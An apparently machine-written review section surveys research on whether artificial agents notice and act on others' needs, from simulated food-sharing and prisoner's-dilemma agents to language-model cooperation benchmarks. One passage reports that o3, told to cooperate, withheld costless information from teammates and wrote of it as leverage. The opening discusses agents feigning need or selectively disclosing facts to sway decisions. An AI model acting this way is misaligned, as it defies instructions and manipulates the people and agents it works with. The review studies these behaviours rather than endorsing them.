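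An agent also cannot fake a need if it doesn't know that anyone is watching, or what they are looking for. The children in the toy-cow study, for example, had little reason to think the absent adult was pretending. A helper that always responds to the same cue loses this advantage once others notice, because they can then fake the cue.

Displays that take little effort are no more reliable than easily made claims. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that displays of emotion can influence how people negotiate, and that an agent can change someone's decision by disclosing only some of the facts, even if all of them are true. B could do something similar by stopping to rest only where A will see it. If A meets B once and has seconds to decide, B has to keep up the act only for those seconds and avoids the burden that deterred the commuter.

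A lie is easier to prove when it is stated than when it is acted out. If B reports a charge of 10% and its log shows 80%, A can prove the report was false. But if B only drives slowly to seem low on charge, it has made no claim and can blame a stiff wheel. Among agents that keep records and punish lies, A may therefore do better to trust what B says than how it moves.

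## Whether noticing a need is enough to produce help

Agent A may know that agent B's battery is nearly flat and still drive past. In Batson's account, empathic concern requires both perceiving the other's need and valuing the other. These are hard to separate in people, but researchers can give a simulated agent one without the other.

### Food to eat or pass on

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, did this with agents that learned to keep their own energy close to a target. Each agent has a drive, D, which is larger the further its energy is from the target. At each step it earns a reward of

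r<sub>t+1</sub> = β(D<sub>t</sub> − D<sub>t+1</sub>),

where β is a positive constant, so it gains when its drive falls and loses when its drive rises.

Their first task imitates an experiment in which Frans de Waal separated two capuchin monkeys with a mesh and gave only one of them access to food. One agent, the possessor, either eats or passes food to its partner at each step. The partner can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and food makes it high. Without food, high energy becomes low with probability 0.1 per step, and low energy stays low. An episode ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row.

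Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor. The first knew only its own energy, while the second could also see its partner's. The third could not see its partner's energy, but half of its partner's drive counted towards its own:

D = D<sub>possessor</sub> + 0.5 D<sub>partner</sub>.

This is coupling, in which one agent's motivational state depends on another agent's state. The fourth possessor was coupled to its partner and could also see its partner's energy.

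Uncoupled possessors rarely passed food, even when they could see that their partner's energy was low, and episodes stayed short. Coupled possessors kept both agents going much longer. Those that could not see their partner's energy passed food very often, apparently more than the partner needed, while those that could see it passed food mainly when it was low.

### Why seeing the need made no difference on its own

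The drive in this task is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. A possessor that eats always has high energy at the next step. If it passes the food, high energy may become low, and low energy stays low. Eating is therefore always better for an uncoupled possessor, and seeing its partner's energy cannot improve its choice. It also loses nothing if its partner's collapse ends the episode, because an agent whose energy is already high earns no further reward by continuing to eat.

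With coupling, the better action depends on both agents. The table gives the expected combined drive one step later, where lower is better.

| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | If the possessor eats | If it passes the food | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.22 | 0.37 | Eat |
| High | Low | 1.55 | 0.37 | Pass |
| Low | High | 0.22 | 3.02 | Eat |
| Low | Low | 1.55 | 3.02 | Eat |

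A coupled possessor that looks one step ahead should pass food only when its own energy is high and its partner's is low. It can follow this rule only if it can see its partner's energy, which is why possessors gave selectively when they were both coupled and able to see. A coupled possessor that cannot see its partner's energy must decide based on how long ago it last passed food. On these numbers, it should pass food every third step, while one that can see would pass food about once every eleven steps.

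The possessor that could not see its partner's energy kept the partner alive without detecting when the partner needed food, which is a problem for the strong version of the perception condition. It could do so because food was unlimited and the partner's need arose at a steady rate. The simulation also detected the need during training, because it had to measure the partner's energy to calculate the possessor's reward.

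### Partners that are harder to reach

In a second task, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. Energy now ranged from −1 to 1 with a target of 0, so too much food was also harmful. In a third task, both agents could move around an open field. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move, and occasional accidents immediately put an agent in this state. Energy fell by 0.001 per step and the episode ended when it reached −1, so the other agent had about 300 steps to bring food.

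Again, only coupled agents learned to share. In the corridor, coupled agents that could not see their partner's energy level fed the partner at widely varying levels. In one episode in the field, a coupled agent fetched food for a partner that could not move, and the partner then started moving again.

### Reading another agent's display

In all these tasks, the simulation supplied the partner's exact energy, either as something the possessor could see or as part of its drive. In Yoshida and Man's follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the possessor must infer the partner's energy from an outward display. Each agent has a fixed function that turns its energy into five visible numbers, a crude version of a facial expression. The possessor has access to its own energy and display, so it can train a network, called a decoder, to work out the energy from the display. It then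 applies the decoder to its partner's display. If the possessor's display looks a certain way when its energy is −0.6, the decoder also assigns −0.6 to a partner with the same display.

This method works only if both agents display their energy in the same way, an assumption Yoshida and Man justify by comparing them to animals of one species. Suppose A's light flashes faster as its battery runs down, while B comes from another manufacturer and flashes faster as its battery fills. A would infer that B was nearly empty when it was full. More training would not correct the mistake, because A learns only from its own light. Self-referenced inference has a different requirement, that agents value the same things. An agent that has never been low on energy may also be bad at recognizing low energy in another.

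The table gives the average length of an episode in the corridor, in steps.

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled, sees the display | 356 | 368 |
| Uncoupled, sees the decoded energy | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupled, sees the display | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupled, sees the decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Uncoupled possessors did badly however much they could see. Coupled possessors did better with a trained decoder, but even with an untrained one, whose output is an arbitrary function of the display, episodes lasted much longer than without coupling. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and suggest that it may be related to energy being continuous, since it did not happen in the simpler food-sharing task. An arbitrary function might sometimes track the partner's energy well enough by luck. Results with untrained decoders varied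 greatly, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±800 steps, so it is unclear how accurately an agent must read its partner.

### Cutting the connection

Aishik Sanyal's *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* repeats the contrast with an agent that does not learn, so that researchers can inspect every step of its calculations. The agent predicts how each possible series of actions would affect its own internal state and chooses the best one. Its distress is the gap between its energy and a target, plus λ times the same gap for its partner. The score it uses to compare actions has no separate term for its partner's welfare.

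In a one-step task, the agent holding the food (the possessor) starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The possessor eats the food if λ is below about 0.91 and passes it if λ is higher. Eating leaves the possessor with 0.79 and its partner with 0.19, while passing leaves them with 0.54 and 0.44. Compared with eating, passing therefore leaves the possessor with 0.25 less energy and its partner with 0.25 more. In a longer task, a coupled possessor fetched food, carried it along a corridor and handed it over at step 9 of 18. An uncoupled possessor ate the food, even when it had access to its partner's state.

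Sanyal's coupled agents stopped helping when he switched off the coupling, and also when he left it on but gave it a wrong value for the partner's energy. A sham intervention did not stop them. Coupling therefore did not make this agent help unless it had accurate information about its partner, unlike in Yoshida and Man's first task, where regular feeding was enough. However, the coupling always carried the partner's energy, so giving the agent separate access to it added nothing. Sanyal therefore could not test whether seeing the need makes giving more selective.

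Coupling did not guarantee help either. In the corridor, a λ of 0.25 was enough to produce help when the agents used little energy. When they used more, the possessor did not help at any value of λ up to 1. These results are exact for one hand-built design with no randomness, so they are weak evidence of how often other agents would behave this way.

### Predicting a partner without caring about it

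*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) separates prediction from concern in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions that minimise expected free energy, which in this game mostly means maximising expected payoffs. Each agent predicts its partner's next move from earlier rounds, and a fixed weight λ, from 0 to 1, sets how much the partner's payoff counts compared with its own. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

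When λ was 0, pairs that learned about each other as they played practically never both cooperated, and neither did pairs without this ability. When λ was 0.6, pairs that could learn both cooperated in 95% of rounds. The payoffs explain why. If A expects B to cooperate with probability q, then in a single round cooperating is better for A than defecting by

5λ − q − 1.

If λ is 0, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is negative for every q, so A should defect whatever it predicts. If λ is 0.6, the advantage is 2 − q, which is always positive, so A should cooperate whatever it predicts. A's prediction can change its best move only when λ is between 0.2 and 0.4.

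Fixed concern therefore made the agents easy to exploit. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with a λ of 0.6 predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating. It earned nothing while its partner earned 5 per round.

Prediction mattered more when agents planned ahead. Against a partner that played tit-for-tat, an agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds if it considered only the current round, but in 95% if it planned two rounds ahead, because it could then foresee that its partner would cooperate in return. Better foresight can increase cooperation without greater concern. However, these agents were predicting their partner's actions rather than inferring its needs.

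### Withholding help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested language models in a game where helpers gave nothing up, unlike a possessor that passes food or an agent that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma. Ten copies of a model each had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information that other agents might hold. A public directory showed who held what. An agent could ask for a piece, and the holder could send a copy and keep its own. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue, but each agent earned money only from its own tasks, so sending information did not affect the sender's earnings. Agents asked for what they needed, so none had to infer an unstated need.

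With perfect play, a group completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To find out why models completed fewer, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. Either the system made all the requests and the models only had to respond, or the models made requests and the system always granted them. The table gives the number of completed tasks as a percentage of perfect play.

| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic responses |
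|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of withholding. It did almost perfectly when the system granted its requests, but very badly when it had to respond to requests itself. In 39.3% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, which Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such notes may rationalise a choice rather than explain it.

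Withholding explains o3-mini's results less well. Having the system make o3-mini's requests should have made its work easier, but it completed far fewer tasks than when it made its own. It also almost never mentioned withholding in its notes. It may instead have struggled to handle so many requests.

Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of a task's value, raised the number of tasks o3 completed from about 34 to 100. Explicitly telling agents to request what they needed, answer requests and submit finished tasks raised it to about 63. Some of the failure may therefore have come from agents not understanding what the general instruction to cooperate required, rather than from indifference to the group. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

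### Bystanders

People also fail to help when they know that someone is in trouble. In a 1968 experiment, Darley and Latané had students talk over an intercom, and one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Many who did not go for help were visibly upset, so they had apparently noticed the emergency and were not indifferent to it. Darley and Latané suggested that each student felt less responsible when others could act.

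Unlike Yoshida and Man's uncoupled possessors, these students seem to have had some concern for the victim. A simple model shows how agents that all care can still leave someone without help. Suppose B has stalled, and every robot nearby values B's rescue at 5 and would lose 2 by carrying it out. A robot on its own should help. With n robots, each preferring that another do it, there is an equilibrium in which each stays away with probability (2/5)<sup>1/(n−1)</sup>. The chance that nobody helps is 16% with two robots and about 32% with five, even though all of them know that B has stalled and want it rescued.

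In this model, perceiving B's need better would change nothing. The robots need a way to decide who will go, such as a rule that the nearest one helps or a request from B to one of them by name. This spreading of responsibility cannot fully explain the failures in the game that Yadav and colleagues used, because each piece of information started with a single agent and at first nobody else could have answered a request for it.

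### If the reward leaves no reason to share

The simulated results largely follow from how the researchers set up the rewards. An agent that gains only from its own energy has no reason to give food away, so it is unsurprising that it eats. In the food-sharing task, one can prove without training any agents that eating is always best for an uncoupled possessor. One can likewise prove that defecting is best in any single round of the prisoner's dilemma when λ is 0. Sanyal accepts that setting λ to 0 in his agent removes the only path by which information about the partner could affect the agent's actions.

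Coupling is open to the same objection. Adding half of the partner's drive to the possessor's amounts to rewarding the possessor for feeding its partner. Sanyal argues that his version differs from a social bonus because the partner's distress changes the agent's own internal state before it plans. The mechanism does differ, and this allowed him to test what happened when he cut the connection. But in both designs, the researcher decided in advance that the partner's condition would matter to the agent.

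The experiments therefore do not rule out that noticing a need sometimes leads an uncoupled agent to help. A might take B's bin just to stop B from blocking the aisle, or because B returns favours. Noticing would then be enough, because A already has a goal that helping serves.

The results show that an agent can have accurate information about another's need, and so satisfy the perception condition, without ever helping. Defenders of the condition can accept this, since they claim only that perception is necessary for cooperation. The comparison between coupled agents is more informative, because it shows what perception adds once an agent has a reason to help. In the food-sharing task, perception kept the possessor from giving away food that its partner did not need. If food had been scarce, that might have determined whether both could survive.

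The training results are also nontrivial, because an agent may fail to discover sharing even if it is the best policy, especially when it has to fetch food and carry it to its partner before it gains anything. Coupled agents learned to do this, including when they had a display instead of direct access to their partner's energy.

However, coupling that depends on a display could give an agent a reason not to look. People who help only to relieve their own distress, a motive that Batson and Shaw describe, can sometimes get relief by leaving instead. Similarly, if A's drive rises only when its camera shows B in trouble, A can lower it by turning the camera away. Yoshida and Man's possessors could not look away from their partner. A designer could remove A's reason to look away by making its drive depend on how likely B is to be in trouble, even when A cannot see B.

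## What theory of mind adds to agents that learn together

A needs some model of B to estimate how likely B is to be in trouble when B is out of sight. The model could be as simple as an average rate of battery use, or it could include B's goals and beliefs. Researchers have compared artificial agents that have this richer kind of model with agents that lack it. Most of these comparisons measure how well the agents perform a joint task, so they are better evidence of what the model adds to cooperation in general than of what it adds to noticing needs.

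### Early systems

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz et al., 2018) describes ToMnet, a neural network that predicts an agent's behaviour from the agent's past actions. It learns what to expect of agents in general, then improves its predictions about a new agent after observing a few steps. It can also infer that an agent has a false belief. But ToMnet only observes, so the study could not show whether better predictions improve cooperation.

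Lim and colleagues tested this in 2020 with their simulated cook, which infers what job its partner has taken on. They had 111 people play a cooking game in five kitchens without communicating. Of these, 28 played with the cook, 27 with a version that planned the same way but ignored its partner's intentions, and 56 in human pairs. A dish earned up to 150 points, minus one for every step it was late. People scored about 122 points more per kitchen with the cook that inferred intentions than with the one that didn't (95% confidence interval 70 to 174), though human pairs did best. When two artificial cooks played together, giving one of them the ability added 27 points, and giving it to the other as well added another 61.

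If the cook inferred that its partner was after the same job, and the partner was closer to it, the cook switched to another job. This saved the most effort in kitchens where the jobs were far apart.

In *TOM2C* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021), agents use a model of their teammates to decide whom to message. Each agent uses a teammate's position and the direction it faces to estimate what it can see. The agent then predicts which target the teammate will choose and decides whether to send it that prediction. For example, robot A might tell B which bin it expects B to fetch. During training, the method identifies messages that don't change the recipient's plan, and agents learn not to send them. In tests where agents had to occupy landmarks or turn cameras to follow moving targets, the method earned more reward with less communication than competing systems. The agents still communicated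 explicitly, but inference reduced the number of messages they needed.

### Reciprocating with partners of the same kind

Agents that give a fixed weight to a partner's payoff are easy to exploit, as the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Albarracin and colleagues showed. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), made the weight depend on what the agent infers about its partner. Their Bayesian Reciprocator, i, tries to maximise

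U<sub>i</sub> = R<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> b<sub>ij</sub>R<sub>j</sub>,

where R<sub>i</sub> is its own payoff, R<sub>j</sub> is the payoff of another player j, and b<sub>ij</sub> is its belief, from 0 to 1, that j is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. If it is sure that j is one, it values j's payoff as much as its own. If it is sure that j is not, it ignores j's payoff entirely, even if j is a harmless altruist.

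Suppose A and B take turns deciding whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 3. If A is a reciprocator, it helps when 3b is greater than 1, that is, when b is above 1/3. A starts with a 0.5 belief that B is a reciprocator, 0.25 that B is selfish and 0.25 that B is an unconditional altruist. Suppose also that each player does the opposite of what it intended 2.5% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives A the following beliefs after one decision by B.

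| What B does | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps on the first turn | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Refuses on the first turn | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Refuses after A has refused | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

B's refusal has opposite effects in the last two rows because A considers what B believed about A. A reciprocator that has just seen A refuse will think A is probably selfish and refuse in turn, so A should expect a partner like itself to refuse. If A's refusal was a mistake, A now helps, B's belief that A is a reciprocator recovers to 0.50, and they cooperate again. Two agents playing tit-for-tat would keep copying each other's refusals until one of them made another mistake.

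Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated populations in which players tended to copy the types that earned the most. In one set of simulations, the options and payoffs were different in every interaction, which ruled out strategies such as tit-for-tat that need one action labelled "cooperate". Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type once each pair interacted at least three times. With nine interactions per pair, they outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes. They also succeeded when players met only once but could watch how others behaved.

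In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bayesian Reciprocators competed with tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and several other fixed rules. The cooperative rules broke down when more than 10% of actions were mistakes, while Bayesian Reciprocators remained the most successful even when 20% to 30% were.

This is good evidence that reciprocity works better with inference than with a short memory of past moves. But the Bayesian Reciprocator also differs from its rivals in what it values, so the simulations do not isolate the effect of theory of mind. The agent knows exactly how much each action would benefit its partner, so it never has to find out what its partner lacks.

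Tit-for-tat could not tell a partner that can't help from one that won't, and the Bayesian Reciprocator does only slightly better. Suppose A is 99% sure that B is a reciprocator and assigns the other 1% to B being selfish. If B refuses once because its battery is flat, A treats the refusal as a possible mistake. Its confidence that B is a reciprocator falls to 72%, so it keeps helping. If B refuses again, A's confidence falls to 6% and it stops. A assumes that mistakes are independent, but a flat battery makes B refuse every time. To judge B correctly, A would have to consider a flat battery as a separate explanation, and it would need evidence other than the refusals to distinguish this from selfishness.

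### Planning around a partner

*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) more closely compares the same agent with and without a model of its partner. The agents keep separate records of what they believe and what they think their partner believes. To plan, an agent predicts what its partner will do given the partner's beliefs and goals, works out its own best response, predicts what each of them will then observe, and repeats this for the next step.

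In one task, two agents in opposite corners of a 3 × 3 grid had to swap places. Without theory of mind, both took the shortest path, collided in the middle and got stuck. When one of them had theory of mind, it predicted that its partner would go through the middle and took a longer route. In the other task, both agents knew of an apple in one corner and were equally far from it. Without theory of mind, both went there and only one could eat. An agent with theory of mind left that apple to its partner, searched elsewhere and found another.

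Pitliya and colleagues say that their agents infer others' beliefs "solely from observable behaviour", but these two results depend very little on that ability. The agent with theory of mind could choose its route before its partner had moved because the researchers had given it its partner's goal and had given both agents the same initial knowledge. Neither task required it to work out an unknown goal or to recognise that its partner was mistaken. Pitliya and colleagues also present the results as illustrations, without averages over many runs, and leave statistical comparisons to future work.

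The baseline in the grid task was also weak, because agents without theory of mind expected their partner to move at random. An agent that assumed others take the shortest path would have avoided the collision without representing any beliefs.

### Working with strangers

The agents that Jha and colleagues trained in many kitchens cooperated well with strangers without any explicit partner model. Another approach to zero-shot coordination is to train with many partners and then identify which of them a stranger resembles. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that a single agent trained with many partners often learns one strategy that works tolerably with all of them. Their method instead trains several specialists and chooses between them during the game.

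They first trained ten pairs of agents in Overcooked, with slightly different rewards so that the pairs developed different habits. They then grouped pairs that could exchange partners without losing much reward. The similarity score for two pairs is their combined reward after exchanging partners divided by their combined reward before. If each original pair earned 200 and the new pairs earned 150 and 130, the similarity would be 280/400 = 0.7. They then trained a specialist for each group to work with its members.

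The agent chooses a specialist by working out which group a stranger belongs to. One network learns to predict the intentions of partners from every group, using a list of 44 possible intentions such as picking up an onion from the pile. Each group also has its own network, which learns to predict only that group's intentions. The agent compares the general network's predictions with each group network's and uses the specialist for the group whose network matches best. At the start of a game it has nothing to compare, so it picks a specialist at random.

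Ni and colleagues compared the method with a single agent that had trained with the whole pool, pairing each with ten new simulated partners in seven kitchens. The method matched or beat the single agent in six kitchens when agents had a full view, and in all seven when they had a partial view. Removing either the grouping or the networks that chose a specialist made the results worse, so the advantage did not come from specialisation alone. In the hardest kitchen, the advantage grew as the pool increased from 5 to 75 pairs.

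However, predicting intentions worked only slightly better than predicting movements. Replacing the 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions lowered average performance only a little. An agent may therefore learn most of what it needs about a stranger's strategy by recognising patterns of movement, without attributing mental states to the stranger.

*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents with theory of mind cope when a teammate changes. The agents trained on combat tasks in the computer game StarCraft. Each agent learned to infer its own goals and beliefs from its own actions, then used what it had learned to infer its teammates' goals and beliefs from their actions. This resembles the self-referenced method of Mohamed and colleagues, but estimates goals and beliefs instead of rewards.

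MetaMind agents won about 83% of games, averaged over 13 maps, when they played with the teammates they had trained with. A rival system called MARIE, which used information from the whole team during training, won about 81%. When the researchers replaced one teammate with an agent from a different training run, MetaMind's median win rate, averaged over eight maps, was 62.7%, while MARIE's was 25.9%. A model of others seemed to matter much more with an unfamiliar teammate. But theory of mind may explain only part of the gap, because the two systems differ in several other ways and MetaMind could adjust its inferences after a few games.

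### Predicting a partner's reasoning

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers a new way to teach one agent about another. In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict the private reasoning of its partner, another copy of the same model. It learned to produce ten vectors (lists of numbers), rather than text, that resemble the partner's internal states at ten points in its reasoning. Training rewarded only this resemblance, not success in the task. During a game, the agent cannot see its partner's reasoning, so it produces the vectors from what it can observe and uses them to decide what to do.

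Sivakumaran and colleagues compared this method with several others in three Overcooked kitchens, playing 30 games in each. The table gives average scores.

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 94.7 |
| Instructed to think about its partner | 96.4 |
| Trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Trained with ToM2Vec | 106.7 |
| Told its partner's intention and next action | 117.7 |

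The second and third agents are controls. Instructing the model to think about its partner helped very little. Training it to predict the partner's reasoning in words helped only slightly more, although it learned from the same source. Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that a description in words commits the agent to a single guess, whereas a vector can represent several possibilities at once. That would explain the result, but a written summary may also leave out details that vectors retain.

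The improvement carried over to partners the agent had not trained with. When paired with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, the trained agent scored an average of 17.3 points more than the original. It also did better in games with hidden information. In the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints, its score rose from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25.

To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers stopped games and asked it multiple-choice questions about its partner, each with six possible answers. Its accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.0% on the partner's next action, from 53.0% to 62.3% on the job the partner was pursuing, and from 41.7% to 52.3% on what the partner thought the agent was doing. The agent had therefore learned something about its partner's goals and beliefs as well as its actions, but it was still wrong about the partner's beliefs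 almost half the time.

Better models of others help with competition as well as cooperation. In the game Decrypto, a team exchanges coded clues while an opponent tries to break the code. With ToM2Vec, an agent decoding a teammate's clues won 14.8% of games, up from 10.4%, and an agent intercepting another team's clues won 93.5%, up from 87.4%.

### Actions that inform a partner

In the experiments so far, working out what an agent is doing depends mostly on the observer. The agent can help by choosing actions that make this clear, which is called implicit communication.

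Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be heading for the charging dock or the shelf beside it. Each of B's ordinary movements is 1.5 times as likely if B wants the dock as if it wants the shelf. A would need to see six independent movements for the odds to favour the dock by more than 9 to 1, since 1.5<sup>5</sup> is about 7.6 and 1.5<sup>6</sup> is about 11.4. If B instead makes an unusually wide turn that is nine times as likely when it wants the dock, A learns nearly as much from that one movement as from six ordinary ones. B can therefore reduce the number of movements A needs to see by choosing one that is easy to interpret.

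Implicit communication thus falls between perceiving a need and being told about it. A still has to infer what B wants from B's action, as it does when it perceives an unstated need. But B has chosen the action partly to inform A, as it would choose a message. To do this, B needs some idea of what A will conclude, so both agents may use theory of mind.

Agents that share a reward already have a reason to inform each other. Suppose the wide turn lowers the robots' shared reward by 0.2, and a correct response from A raises it by 1. If the turn raises A's chance of responding correctly from 50% to 90%, they gain 0.4 on average and lose 0.2. But they may never discover this by trial and error, because B gains nothing from turning widely until A has learned to interpret the turn, which A can't do until B starts making it.

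A designer can help by adding a bonus for actions that make A's beliefs more accurate. For example, the bonus could be a constant, α, times the increase in the logarithm of the probability A assigns to B's true goal. If the turn raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the increase is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. Even before A had learned to respond, B would make the turn for the bonus alone if α were above about 0.34. The bonus must reward accuracy, because an agent rewarded for any change in its partner's beliefs could earn the bonus by misleading its partner. If α is too high, B will spend its time demonstrating its intentions instead of delivering bins.

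Agents can also develop a code while training together. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions, and Bob tries to guess the number from her action. He gains 1 if he is right, loses 1 if he is wrong, and can decline to guess. There are 24 ways to assign a different action to each number, and each pair may settle on a different one. With a new Alice, Bob would lose 0.5 on average by guessing at random, so he should decline at first. The game reveals the number after each round, so he can work out her code once he has seen three different actions. This takes just over four rounds on average if each number is equally likely.

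Bob can learn the code only because he finds out the right answer. Without such feedback, a private code is useless to a stranger. In the StarCraft experiment, one system relied on messages that its agents had learned to exchange in training. Its coordination collapsed when a newcomer joined the team, because the newcomer used a different code. MetaMind agents could still interpret what the newcomer did. This supports perceiving what others are doing instead of waiting for messages, but mainly for agents without a common language, since agents that share a language such as English do not have to invent a code.

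Like a message, implicit communication cannot convey a need that B does not know about.

### Cost, error and depth

Modeling other agents can take a lot of computation. In Pitliya and colleagues' grid task, an agent chooses among nine actions at each step and plans three steps ahead. If it considers only itself, there are 9<sup>3</sup> = 729 sequences of actions. With one partner, there are 81<sup>3</sup>, or about 531,000, joint sequences, and with two partners there are about 387 million. The method discards unlikely branches to save time, but the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

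The Bayesian Reciprocator faces a similar problem if it has to represent what A thinks B thinks about A, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by recording what each group of players has observed together, and assuming that everyone in the group draws the same conclusions. If interactions are all private or all public, the number of records grows only in proportion to the number of players. If different players see different things, there may be up to 2<sup>N</sup> records for N players, or about a million for 20.

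This shortcut also makes the agent vulnerable to misperception. When players met only once and everyone watched everyone else, Bayesian Reciprocators coped with mistaken actions in more than 20% of cases. But if players misperceived 7.5% or more of what they watched, selfish players took over. Everyone sees the same thing after a mistaken action, whereas a misperception leaves players disagreeing about what happened without realising it, and one may refuse to help for reasons that the other cannot reconstruct.

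Agents can also fail to coordinate because of how deeply each reasons about the other. In the task with the known apple, an agent at depth 0 ignores its partner and goes for the apple. At depth 1, it expects a depth-0 partner to go there, so it looks elsewhere. At depth 2, it expects a depth-1 partner to look elsewhere, so it goes for the apple. If both agents are at depth 1, neither eats the apple, and if one is at depth 0 and the other at depth 2, they compete for it. An agent does best by reasoning exactly one step further than its partner, so deeper reasoning can make things worse. Pitliya and colleagues did not encounter this problem because only one of their two agents had theory of mind.

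One solution is to estimate how deeply a partner reasons. In Sivakumaran and colleagues' Overcooked experiments, a method that does this, Adaptive ToM, averaged 98.9, compared with 94.7 for the original model, but it did slightly worse than the original in one of the three kitchens. Another is a rule that distinguishes between the agents. When two of the cooks designed by Lim and colleagues want the same job, the one further away gives it up, so they don't both abandon it. These cooks reason to only one level and don't need to estimate each other's depth.

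### From a partner's goal to a partner's need

These experiments support the weak version of the perception condition only indirectly. A model of others improved joint performance in most comparisons, but agents used it mainly to predict a partner's actions, avoid duplicating work or choose a compatible strategy. Most tasks also gave the agents a shared reward, so an agent had a reason to complete any unfinished job, whether or not it understood that its partner was struggling.

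Knowing a partner's goal is still a large part of detecting an instrumental need. If A infers that B is heading for the packing station and sees that a fallen shelf blocks the way, A only has to compare the two to conclude that B needs help. But a model that predicts goals does not necessarily make this comparison. The networks used by Ni and colleagues could identify that a partner intended to deliver a dish, but their training did not require them to predict whether the partner would succeed.

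ToM2Vec might do better, because it learns to predict a partner's reasoning in general instead of choosing from a fixed list. If B often reasoned about its low battery during training, A could learn to anticipate such thoughts from B's situation. A would not learn to anticipate a need that B was unaware of, because that need would never appear in B's reasoning.

The same experiment also gives some support to the view that agents should state their needs, at least when they know their own intentions and can report them honestly. The agent that was given its partner's intention and next action scored 23 points higher than the original model, almost twice the gain from inferring the partner's reasoning. That information was taken from the partner's next turn, so it was unusually complete and truthful, and a real message might help less.

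A more direct test would give one cook a problem partway through a game, such as a knife that no longer cuts, and prevent it from sending messages. Researchers could measure how soon a partner with a model of others takes over the chopping, compared with a partner without one. They would also need a version in which the first cook stops chopping because it has chosen a different job. A partner that took over equally quickly in both versions would be responding to the uncut onions rather than to the first cook's need.

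## How well language-model agents notice unstated needs

Some tests of language models come closer to the blunt-knife experiment than the cooking games did. In each test, researchers identified a particular need and checked whether an agent responded to it. Most of the needs belong to people who use the agent as an assistant, and the rest belong to the agent's teammates. All the tests date from 2026, but many of the models were already at least a year old, so the scores don't show the limits of the technology.

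### What a request leaves out

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone tasks. In each task, a user makes a simple request but leaves out something that matters to the result. For example, one user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. If the agent only connects the AirPods, each person hears a single stereo channel, and a balance setting makes one earbud much louder than the other. To pass, the agent must find these settings, switch to mono, centre the balance and keep the podcast playing. Other tasks involve irreversible actions, private information or users with disabilities.

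One language model simulated the phone by following written rules. Another checked the agent's actions against several conditions, all of which the agent had to meet to pass. The table gives some of the results, from February 2026.

| Model | Tasks passed | Average share of conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% |
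| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9% | 37.8% |

GPT-5 did better than two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 runs in which agents met only some of the conditions. The agents often acted without first checking things like the calendar or the current settings, so they missed evidence of unstated needs.

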